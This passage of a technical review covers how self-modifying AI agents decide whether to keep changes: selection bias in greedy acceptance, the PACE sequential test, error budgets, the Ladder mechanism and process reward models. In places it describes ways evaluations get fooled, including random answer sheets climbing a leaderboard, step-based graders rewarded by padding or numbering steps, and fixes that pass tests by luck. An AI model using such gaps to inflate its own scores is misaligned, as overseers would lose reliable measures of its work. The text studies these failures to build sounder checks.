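plus the average of c, which is zero if the tasks are new.

Suppose four candidates are equally good, so s and h² are zero, and any two of them differ on 10% of tasks, so v is 0.05. With 16 tasks, the false gain is 1.03 × √(0.05/16) = 0.058, or about 5.8 points. With 256 tasks, 16 times as many, it is still about 1.4 points, a quarter as large, because the false gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

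The winner's curse is weaker when the candidates' true gains differ. If those gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's lead on 16 tasks averages 7.7 points, of which 4.3 come from luck. On 256 tasks, the lead averages 5.3 points, and only 0.4 come from luck.

The formula covers the best-scoring candidate in every round, including rounds where the rule rejects it. When most proposals are harmful, the bias is larger among accepted candidates alone. If a candidate is truly 6 points worse than the incumbent and the test has a standard error of 6 points, a greedy rule accepts it about 16% of the time. The measured gain in those cases averages about 3 points, so the log records a small improvement when the agent has become 6 points worse.

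### What happened in running loops

Hu and Tang tested the theory on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, with weights and code fixed. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers by intent (Banking77), and grade-school math (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on a held-out set of 600 tasks.

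The starting instructions were single sentences such as "Classify the question," and on TREC at least 75% of the first rewrites improved on them. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

The theory predicted the average bias fairly well in the first round, before any tasks were reused. With 16 selection tasks, accepted changes overstated their true gain by 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 tasks, they overstated it by 3.2 points, against a predicted 3.8. But predictions for individual settings could be several points off. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the observed bias was 12.9 points, against a predicted 7.0. The formula can therefore be used to judge roughly how much to distrust a score, but not to correct a particular one.

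These first-round figures come from an analysis that Hu and Tang added afterwards to a larger study. They had pre-registered five hypotheses for that study, meaning they wrote them down before it began. The clearest result was that using more selection tasks reduced inflation, which is the final incumbent's selection score minus its held-out accuracy. Under greedy acceptance, inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

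The other hypotheses did less well:

- *Larger selection sets lead to larger true gains.* This held on TREC, where going from 16 tasks to 256 raised the gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a 7-billion one. There was no clear effect on GSM8K.
- *Greedy acceptance on 16 tasks makes the agent worse on Banking77.* Three earlier runs had lost an average of 5.4 points. The eight new ones lost 0.6, which could easily be chance, although their selection scores rose by 12.5.
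- *Two more careful acceptance rules beat greedy acceptance.* Neither did.

A more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same inflation when it started from an already good instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the reported gains from its loops averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points respectively.

The inflation also appeared in GEPA, the prompt optimizer. With 16 validation tasks, its gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points by its own scores, but the true gain was 1.2. A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not detectably improve the prompts it returned. One possible reason is that smaller sets let it try many more candidates on a fixed budget.

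### PACE: betting on the candidate

PACE, the rule that ZayxShawn proposes in place of greedy acceptance, asks for stronger evidence before it accepts a change. It works like a series of bets on the candidate:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, go to the next task.
3. After a win, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ. After a loss, multiply it by 1 − λ. The bet λ is one half, so the wealth grows by half or is cut in half.
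4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20.
5. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, wins and losses are equally likely, so the bets are fair. *Ville's inequality* limits how often such a candidate can pass, because a gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units.

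If many gamblers each start with 1 and stop on reaching 20, fair games cannot raise their average wealth above 1. At most one in twenty can therefore reach 20, because any more would bring the average above 1 by themselves. This limit applies however long they play, so PACE can check the result after every task and stop early. An ordinary 5% significance test would lose its guarantee if someone checked it repeatedly and stopped at the first success.

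The wealth must grow 20-fold, and each win multiplies it by 1.5. Eight straight wins are enough because they multiply it by 25.6, while seven multiply it by only 17.1. One loss halves the wealth, so the wins must then multiply it by 40. That takes ten wins, since nine multiply it by only 38.4.

This strictness makes PACE miss some real improvements. A candidate that wins 60% of the discordant tasks is better than the incumbent, but with a bet of one half, six wins and four losses multiply the wealth by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.71. More tasks don't help, because the wealth tends to keep shrinking. At that bet size, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of discordant tasks.

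#### How many false changes it accepted

ZayxShawn ran two experiments that changed only the prompt, and counted an accepted edit as a "false commit" if it did not raise accuracy on 120 held-out problems. False commits therefore include edits with no effect, and may include improvements too small to show up on 120 problems.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it greatly improved the agent. On math problems, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false and 10% to 33% lowered accuracy. PACE made one change per run, the right one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance. When ZayxShawn planted a milder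 instruction, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance 18.

In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied randomly between attempts. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted either no changes or about one change every three runs. Its reported false rate of 33% for two of the models is therefore based on about one accepted change each, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

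The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests fifty worthless candidates could produce up to 2.5 false acceptances on average. The guarantee also assumes that each candidate is fixed before its test begins and that the test tasks are fresh. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if a system first picks the best of several candidates or reuses tasks from earlier rounds. ZayxShawn's own loop reuses the same 40 problems, so the theorem doesn't cover its low error rate over whole runs, which is an experimental result.

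### Fewer mistakes or more progress

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules over whole runs. The first accepts the best candidate only if its wins over the incumbent are significant at the 5% level in a McNemar test. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The third, the pilot-calibrated rule, uses an earlier experiment to estimate how good rewrites usually are and discounts measured gains accordingly.

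The table gives the average held-out gain, in points, with 16 selection tasks and eight runs per cell.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the pilot-calibrated rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed any sign of the improvement it was meant to bring.

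This seems to conflict with ZayxShawn's results because the two papers measure different things. ZayxShawn mainly counts false changes, and a rule that accepts almost nothing will make few of them. Hu and Tang measure the agent's final performance, which also depends on the improvements a rule accepts. In their greedy runs with the 7-billion-parameter model and 256 tasks on TREC, 16 of the 54 accepted changes were harmful, but the agent still gained 20.4 points. With 16 tasks, the McNemar test accepted only one change in eight runs. That change was good, but the average gain was just 1.8 points.

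The tasks also differ. ZayxShawn's agent could find either one very large improvement or very little, and a strict rule handles both cases well. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models made about half of their final gain after the first round, through smaller changes that a strict test often misses. Randomness in ZayxShawn's second experiment also produced more false improvements that greedy acceptance could accept, whereas Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per task and stored the result.

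Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions with fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, a greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while a PACE decision raised it by 0.02. With 128 tasks, greedy decisions raised it by 0.50 points and PACE decisions by 0.43. For whole runs, they used a related test that adjusts the size of its bets, with three runs per setting. On TREC with the smaller model and 16 tasks, this test accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 tasks, the test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8.

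Nobody has yet shown that PACE itself does better or worse than greedy acceptance over long runs with many modest improvements to find. It makes most sense for an agent that already works well, where accepting a bad change does more harm than missing an improvement. ZayxShawn likewise advises against it when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would be worse than accepting a bad change.

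### Limiting errors over a whole run

A system can limit the chance of any false acceptance during a run by dividing one error budget among all its tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives test number k an error budget of δ/(k(k + 1)), where δ is the total. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests the system runs. With a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%. In a betting test like PACE, the wealth needed for acceptance would rise from 40 at the first test to 2,200 at the tenth.

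Later improvements become much harder to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would detect a true gain of 0.10 in simulated data with at most 512 observations. It would detect the gain 28.7% of the time at a 5% error level, and 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Their choice of bet caused part of this weakness, but even the best possible test at the stricter level would detect the gain less than 15% of the time.

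In four sets of simulated runs, between 3% and 4% of runs had at least one false acceptance when each test had its own 5% limit, compared with about 0.2% under the shared budget. Nearly all the false acceptances that the shared budget prevented were of changes with no effect, so it prevented little real damage. It also rejected useful changes, testing took more resources, and the final agents were worse in all four sets.

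Wu and colleagues also tried the method on changes to weights. They trained three copies of an image classifier at different learning rates, chose the best on one set of images, and compared it with the classifier it was copied from on a separate set. In the first round, the best copy gained 11.7 points on the first set and 11.9 on the second, and the system accepted the new weights. In the next round, the best copy gained 0.4 points on the first set but lost 0.02 on the second, and the system kept the old weights. These two decisions demonstrate the procedure but are too few to establish its error rate.

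*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a fixed error budget to changes to a coding agent's harness and to a small component that steers its frozen model. With all the methods enabled, one model solved 28 of 52 software tasks instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Letting the agent test and repair its own work contributed to those gains, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule for accepting changes.

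Testing several candidates together can save money. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run all the candidates through the tasks in one random order and reuse the incumbent's results in every comparison. The outcome is a candidate that meets the requirements, a finding that none does, or no decision if the testing budget runs out first. The requirements can include no loss on a set of control tasks. All the rounds share one error budget. The test uses earlier scores to predict later ones so that it can stop sooner.

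In six recorded runs in which a Qwen model rewrote its own prompt, the test needed on average 19.4% of the scores that full testing would have required, and none of its verdicts differed from those that full testing on the same tasks would have given. The guarantee doesn't cover new tasks, so a candidate could pass correctly and still be ahead only because of the particular tasks in the set.

### Reusing one selection set

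Most loops use the same selection set in every round, which over time favors changes that suit those particular tasks. After allowing for any luck in the starting instruction's score, the incumbent's inflation in Hu and Tang's greedy runs with 16 tasks rose from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points from round 11 on. With 256 tasks, it rose from 0.0 to 1.7 points.

Reusing the selection set also affects later decisions. Suppose an incumbent solves 60% of tasks in general but 12 of the 16 in the selection set (75%). A candidate that solves 65% in general is better, but it will solve only about 10 of the 16 on average and will usually lose. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. The incumbent's lucky score makes a greedy rule stricter, so the rule rejects more bad changes as well as more good ones.

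Drawing new tasks for every round removes the incumbent's lucky score but doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In a small experiment on TREC with 64 tasks, loops with fresh tasks accepted 33 changes over three runs, compared with 16 when the tasks stayed the same. A larger share of those changes was harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The fresh-task loops also had fewer valid candidates to choose from, so the fresh tasks may not account for all of the difference, but the result is consistent with the idea that lock-in can sometimes help.

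#### The Ladder

This problem arose earlier in machine learning competitions, where participants submit predictions, see their scores on a public leaderboard, and use those scores to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. For questions with two possible answers, the participant submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score slightly better than chance, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages. The combined sheet scores well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other questions.

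Their remedy, the *Ladder mechanism*, reveals a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin η:

- If the new error rate is more than η below the best one so far, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and makes it the new best.
- Otherwise, it reports the old best again.

A participant who submits random answer sheets now usually learns nothing, because few of them beat the previous best score by the required margin, η. The reported error rate can fall only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, which limits how much participants can learn about the hidden answers from the scores.

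On an ordinary leaderboard with n questions, the attack can produce an error in the reported best score that grows like √(k/n) after k submissions. With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but increases the second by only about 11%.

The drawback of the Ladder is that it ignores improvements smaller than its margin. In the proof in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the margin is (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k candidates and n tasks. With 100 candidates, that is about 15 points for 4,000 tasks and 59 points for 40. A self-modifying agent tested on 40 tasks could almost never improve by enough to meet this requirement.

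Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a practical version that sets the margin from the data. A submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the paired difference, which is about 5 points when two versions differ on 10% of 40 tasks. They describe this test as a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use. When they simulated the attack, the test allowed only a small bias. On 1,785 submissions to a real competition, it produced nearly the same rankings as the original leaderboard. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm there.

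The Ladder has another drawback when used as an acceptance rule. A competitor can keep working on a submission that narrowly missed the margin, and several small improvements together may eventually exceed it. But a loop with a single incumbent discards each rejected candidate, so these small improvements can't accumulate.

The theorem also assumes that participants learn about the hidden answers only through the reported scores. Many self-modifying systems show the proposer much more; the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, shows it failure logs and private tests.

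#### Measuring the gain on other tasks

Even if a loop reuses its selection set, its developers can measure the final result on different tasks. Hu and Tang did this with 64 tasks not used in selection, scoring only the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds. For loops with 16 selection tasks, this took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number used to test candidates. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average true gain was 6.2 points, so a single estimate was still too rough to show whether a typical run had helped. Hu and Tang calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

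A developer may also want to know how well a search method works in general, but one run isn't enough to judge by because its result depends partly on luck. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the score of one winning prompt from the average score that winners would get on new tasks if someone repeated the whole tuning procedure. Their method takes a fixed shortlist of candidates from a finished search and a separate pool of tasks. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results.

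The guarantee applies to that shortlist and that weighting. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 70% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 60%, so the estimate is close to an unweighted average over the shortlist. A developer who plans to deploy the single best prompt needs a separate estimate for that prompt.

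## Process reward models: scoring the steps as well as the result

Process reward models (PRMs) score each step of an attempt, while outcome rewards score only the final result. For example, a small Qwen model was asked for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It began by noting that cosine repeats every 360 degrees, and correctly reduced 568 to 208. It then claimed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and led it toward 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The outcome reward for this solution is zero, but a good PRM would give high scores to the first two steps and a low score to the third.

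The example comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find such errors.

### The definition

Write p for the problem and τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ) for the *trajectory*, the full sequence of steps in an attempt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of trained grader:

- An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives the whole trajectory one score, r = R(p, τ).
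- A PRM gives each step a score that depends on the problem and the steps so far, rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ).

A simple program can often compute an outcome reward, but a PRM is always a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts PRMs with programmatic checks on each step, which need no step labels and can't be misled by persuasive wording, but work only where someone can specify what counts as a valid step.

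### Labels from people

The most direct way to train a PRM is to have people mark the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators grade-school math problems, each with a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

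The main finding was that models with similar final-answer error rates can differ in how often their reasoning is faulty. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate human solutions. With an ORM choosing among 96 attempts, the first model got 16.6% of final answers wrong and the second got 14.8% wrong. Among solutions with right answers, however, 12.4% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% of the second's. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed.

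Replacing the ORM with a PRM made little difference for the second model. Final-answer errors fell from 14.8% to 14.1%, and faulty reasoning from 4.4% to 3.5%. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM had largely learned to recognize correct steps by itself, perhaps because in simple arithmetic it is hard to reach the right answer with incorrect steps.

The PRM did better in a larger study on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on solutions to competition problems and released them as the dataset PRM800K. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They mostly saw solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, because these were sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way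 made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

On recent science and math exams, the PRM picked a correct solution out of 100 attempts for 72.9% of questions, the ORM for 63.8%, and a majority vote over the final answers for 61.3%. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled comparison in which the large PRM labeled the data in place of humans. Step labels again gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

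### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive. A method called Math-Shepherd replaces them with computation, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how they applied it:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model's solution, divided into steps.
2. After each step, have a model finish the solution eight times from that point.
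3. Count how many of the eight continuations reach the known answer.

A step's *soft* label is the fraction of continuations from it that succeed, and its *hard* label is 1 if any succeed and 0 otherwise. Training needs only the first error, so a related method called OmegaPRM looks for it by binary search, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains. If any continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half. Otherwise, it moves to the first. A 16-step solution needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16.

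The soft label estimates

V(τ₁, …, τᵢ) = P(right final answer | p, τ₁, …, τᵢ, completing model)

This is the chance of success from this step onward, called a *value* in reinforcement learning. It isn't the same as correctness, so a hard label can reject a valid step or accept a wrong one. Suppose a step is valid but leaves a hard problem, which the completing model solves 10% of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, in which case the valid step gets a hard label of 0. Suppose instead that a step is wrong, but the model notices and recovers 20% of the time. At least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, in which case the wrong step gets a label of 1.

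*SCAN* reports both kinds of error in real data. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues) treats small samples as a main source of error, and more continuations would make the estimate of V more precise. But even a perfect estimate of V would not measure correctness.

A step's value also depends on which model continues from it, so the value can change when a model modifies itself. If a candidate gains a calculator, a step that leaves a long multiplication to do is no longer likely to lead to a wrong answer. A PRM trained on the incumbent's continuations would still give that step a low score.

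### From step scores to one number

To compare two attempts, a grader has to combine each attempt's step scores into one number. Common rules take the last score, the minimum, the product or the mean. The table applies these rules to four invented attempts.

| Trajectory | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
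| Four steps at 0.95 and one, in the middle, at 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| The same five, plus five trivial steps at 0.99 before the last | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

If a new prompt only makes the agent split its work into smaller steps, an attempt might go from the first row to the second. The product falls from 0.77 to 0.60, so the change looks harmful, while the other three rules give the same score as before. If the new prompt adds trivial steps around a bad one, as in the last row, the mean rises by a tenth although the mistake is still there. The last score misses the mistake unless the PRM also gives lower scores to the steps after it.

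In theory, the right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to judge each step, so the product of the scores estimates the probability that every step is correct. If the probabilities were perfect, splitting a step in two wouldn't change the product, because a step scored 0.95 would become, for example, two halves scored about 0.975 each, which multiply to 0.95. The product falls if the PRM gives each half the same score it would have given the whole step.

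The PRM that Uesato and colleagues trained estimates whether all the steps so far are correct, so its last score already covers the whole solution. The last score of a PRM trained on continuations does too. If the chance of success is 0.5 after each of four steps, the solution has a 0.5 chance of being right, but multiplying the four scores gives about 0.06.

The evidence that this matters in practice is weaker. In Lightman and colleagues' main experiment, selecting by the product gave a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and selecting by the minimum did so for 77.6%. They noted that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues recommend the last score for PRMs trained on continuations, but not all of their detailed results support this. For three publicly available PRMs of this kind, the last score was never the best of the three rules on average,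 though the differences were mostly under two points. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which used PRM scores to filter training data, got its best results with the mean and found that the sum favored longer trajectories.

These tests compared solutions from one model, whose style varied little. A self-modification can change the style of every solution at once, and a small bias about length then shifts all their scores in the same direction. Before scoring, a grader should divide both versions' work into steps in the same way. Zheng and colleagues had to do this for ProcessBench, because some models put a double line break after every short remark and others rarely used one. They had a language model divide the solutions into steps again, and discarded the few whose answers changed.

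### How well PRMs find mistakes

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to math problems that range from grade-school to Olympiad level. The grader must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. Annotators with doctoral-level math training determined the correct answers. ProcessBench dropped any solution on which fewer than three of five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of the candidates.

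The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without, so it penalizes a grader that approves everything. On the hardest set of problems, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels correctly judged 95% of the solutions without an error but only 4% of those with one, for an F1 of 7.7.

ProcessBench also shows how often solutions with correct final answers contain an error in their steps: 3.5% of the time for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. A PRM can add the most in these cases. The last column of the table gives the share of them in which the grader located the error, averaged over the four sets of problems.

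| Grader | Average F1 | Errors located behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, Math-Shepherd's labels | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| 7B PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find errors | 61.9 | not reported |
| o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 87.9 | not reported |

The first three PRMs started from the same model and differ in their training labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built the two PRMs named Qwen by keeping only training solutions where the continuations and a language model judge agreed on the location of the error. In an earlier trial, this filter kept about 40% of the data.

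All these scores are from 2024 and early 2025. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared PRMs and found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result, although the paper's new method beat it on the MATH problems. The comparison doesn't show how well the newest general models do. ProcessBench probably has little room left to separate those models, since o1-mini already reached 87.9 in 2024.

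According to Liu and colleagues, newer benchmarks include GR-Ben, which covers errors in science and logic; MedPRMBench, which covers medical reasoning; and PRM-BiasBench, which alters solutions in controlled ways to test whether the scores change when they shouldn't.

#### A good selector can be a poor error finder

Before ProcessBench, researchers usually tested a PRM by having it choose the best of several solutions and then checking that solution's final answer. This test and ProcessBench can rank PRMs in opposite orders. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained one PRM on labels from continuations, one on a language model's judgments of the same solutions, and one on the human labels of PRM800K. The three PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench were 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5, respectively. When they chose among eight solutions, their accuracies were 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%, all below the 66.2% from a majority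 vote.

This is because a test that checks only final answers gives a PRM no credit for rejecting a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and can even count against it for doing so. Several PRMs built with this test in mind seem to have shifted toward judging answers rather than steps. Four of them gave the final step, which usually contains the answer, the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Under the minimum rule, such a PRM often works like an ORM.

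### PRMs that write out a check

The PRMs described so far are *discriminative*, meaning they read the steps and output numbers. A *generative* PRM first writes an analysis and then derives a score from it. In the cosine example, the general model QwQ-32B-Preview tested the claimed identity on an angle of 30 degrees, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the first wrong step. A person can check that kind of argument but not a bare score of 0.2.

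Liu and colleagues describe several ways to build a generative reward model. ThinkPRM trains on long written verifications. GenPRM also writes and runs code to check a step. StepWiser uses reinforcement learning to learn to judge each chunk of reasoning by how much it changes the chance of success. In direct comparisons, generative reward models usually do better than discriminative ones built on the same model, especially at choosing between solutions. They are also slower and use more compute, which adds up when a search has to grade every step of every candidate.

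### PRMs for agents and code

It is often unclear what counts as a correct step for an agent. Opening the wrong file, for example, may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule something out. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which introduces a PRM for data-analysis agents, surveys some of the ways designers have dealt with this. Web-Shepherd checks a web-browsing agent's progress against a list of subgoals. Agent-PRM estimates how much an action improves the chances of success. SWE-PRM uses a proprietary general model to guide agents that write software.

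*PRO-CUA* (2026) grades the actions of agents that operate a computer by giving a model the instruction, the history and the proposed action, and asking for a pass or a fail. An older approach rewarded an action only if it matched what an expert had done, so it penalized valid alternatives and could not handle situations that no expert demonstration covered.

*Orchard* (2026) addresses the problem of coding agents whose fixes pass the tests by luck. A language model reads the whole trajectory and scores it between 0 and 1 on seven criteria. One concerns the fix, and the other six concern how the agent checked its work, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduced the bug and took failures seriously. The judge is given a reference fix but is told not to require a match. This is not strictly a PRM, because it gives one score to the whole process, but like a PRM, it rewards a good process.

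### Using a PRM to compare two versions

A PRM can serve as the fitness function for a self-modifying system, whether the change is to weights, prompts or code. The comparison would go like this:

1. Fix the PRM, the way of dividing work into steps and the rule for combining scores, so that the candidate can't alter them.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same n tasks.
3. Score every step and combine the scores into one number S for each trajectory.
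4. For each task, compute d = S(candidate) − S(incumbent). Average these to get the measured gain, with standard error s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of d across tasks.
5. Pass the result to the acceptance rule, and inspect the steps whose scores account for the difference.

Scoring ten steps on each of 40 tasks does not give 400 independent observations, because an early mistake can cause errors in later steps. The standard error should therefore be calculated with the task as the unit.

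Suppose the incumbent handles a typical bug by reading the code (step score 0.9), editing it (0.8) and declaring the job done (0.3). The candidate reads the code (0.9), writes a failing test (0.9), makes the edit (0.8) and runs the test again (0.9). Multiplying the step scores gives 0.22 for the incumbent and 0.58 for the candidate. An outcome reward might pass both attempts, while the step scores show where they differ.

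Locating the change is harder in longer trajectories. Once the two versions act differently, they face different situations, so their later steps can't be compared one to one. A cleaner method would be to stop a recorded trajectory at some point, have each version propose the next step, and score both proposals. This test isolates single decisions but misses changes that improve results only after several steps.

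### Do step scores improve the verdict?

#### More signal per task

Step scores are finer-grained than pass or fail, which can reduce the noise in a comparison. In the earlier example of two equally good versions tested on the same 40 tasks, the standard error of the outcome comparison was 5 points. If the per-task difference in PRM score between the versions has a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.016.

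But suppose the candidate also numbers its steps, and the PRM scores numbered steps 0.03 higher for no good reason. This false gain is 1.9 standard errors with 40 tasks and 3.8 with 160, so adding tasks makes the wrong verdict more certain. The statistical tests described earlier don't help, because the PRM's score really has gone up. To trust the extra signal, a developer needs evidence that the PRM's errors are about the same for both versions, and accuracy on ProcessBench doesn't establish that.

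The advantage over a good ORM can also be small. When choosing among eight solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was right 69.3% of the time, and an ORM of the same size 68.9%. A PRM can be too weak to help when the system it grades is stronger. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 67.6% of the time with solutions from a model of its own size, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote. With solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model, it was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the vote. A system that keeps improving its weights would need a PRM that improves too, and then scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.

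#### Credit for partial progress

If both versions fail every task in a hard set, outcome scores can't distinguish them. Step scores can show that one goes wrong at step three and the other at step nine, which helps evaluators decide where to look next. But the second version isn't necessarily closer to a solution, since it may have spent its first eight steps restating the problem.

Lightman and colleagues saw this in an early phase of their labeling, when solutions continued from steps that people had approved. Some solutions progressed very slowly through long series of reasonable remarks. A PRM trained on correctness would score these remarks highly. One trained on continuations should measure progress better, because its score should rise only when success becomes more likely. The PRM trained on correctness may therefore be worse for awarding partial credit, even though it is better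 at finding mistakes.

#### A verdict without an answer key

A trained PRM can grade tasks that have no reference answer, which self-modifying agents will often encounter. But training it still depends on known answers or human labels, and it is unclear how far its accuracy extends beyond the tasks it was trained on.

Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept its lead on physics and chemistry exam questions that were newer than its training data. However, PRMs can do worse on harder problems. The original Math-Shepherd PRM's F1 fell from 47.9 on grade-school problems to 23.8 on the hardest set. The PRM trained on human labels scored higher but also fell, from 68.2 to 44.3. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models still perform poorly on new subjects, difficulty levels and formats. A self-modification can by itself introduce a new format.

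Even experts find it hard to judge steps without a reference solution. The ProcessBench annotators became slow and hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions.

### Has anyone used step scores to accept a self-modification?

A limited search turned up no published system that accepts or rejects changes to itself on the basis of a PRM's scores. Several come close:

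- *SE-Agent* (2025) revises and recombines a coding agent's attempts at a task, and picks among them using a weighted sum of task completion, reasoning quality and efficiency. It selects a trajectory for one task and leaves the agent as it was.
- *Reward Engine* (2026) builds a set of criteria with executable checks, attacks it and repairs it. The reward changes, while the agent it grades stays fixed.
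- Lin and colleagues call their evaluation of self-evolving agents "process-level," but they mean testing the agent at successive checkpoints, not scoring its reasoning steps.

Training against a PRM changes a model's weights, as in PRO-CUA and the work of Uesato and colleagues. The step scores shape the update, but a separate measure determines whether to keep the result. Uesato and colleagues trained for five rounds and kept the version with the fewest wrong final answers, even when a PRM had supplied the reward.

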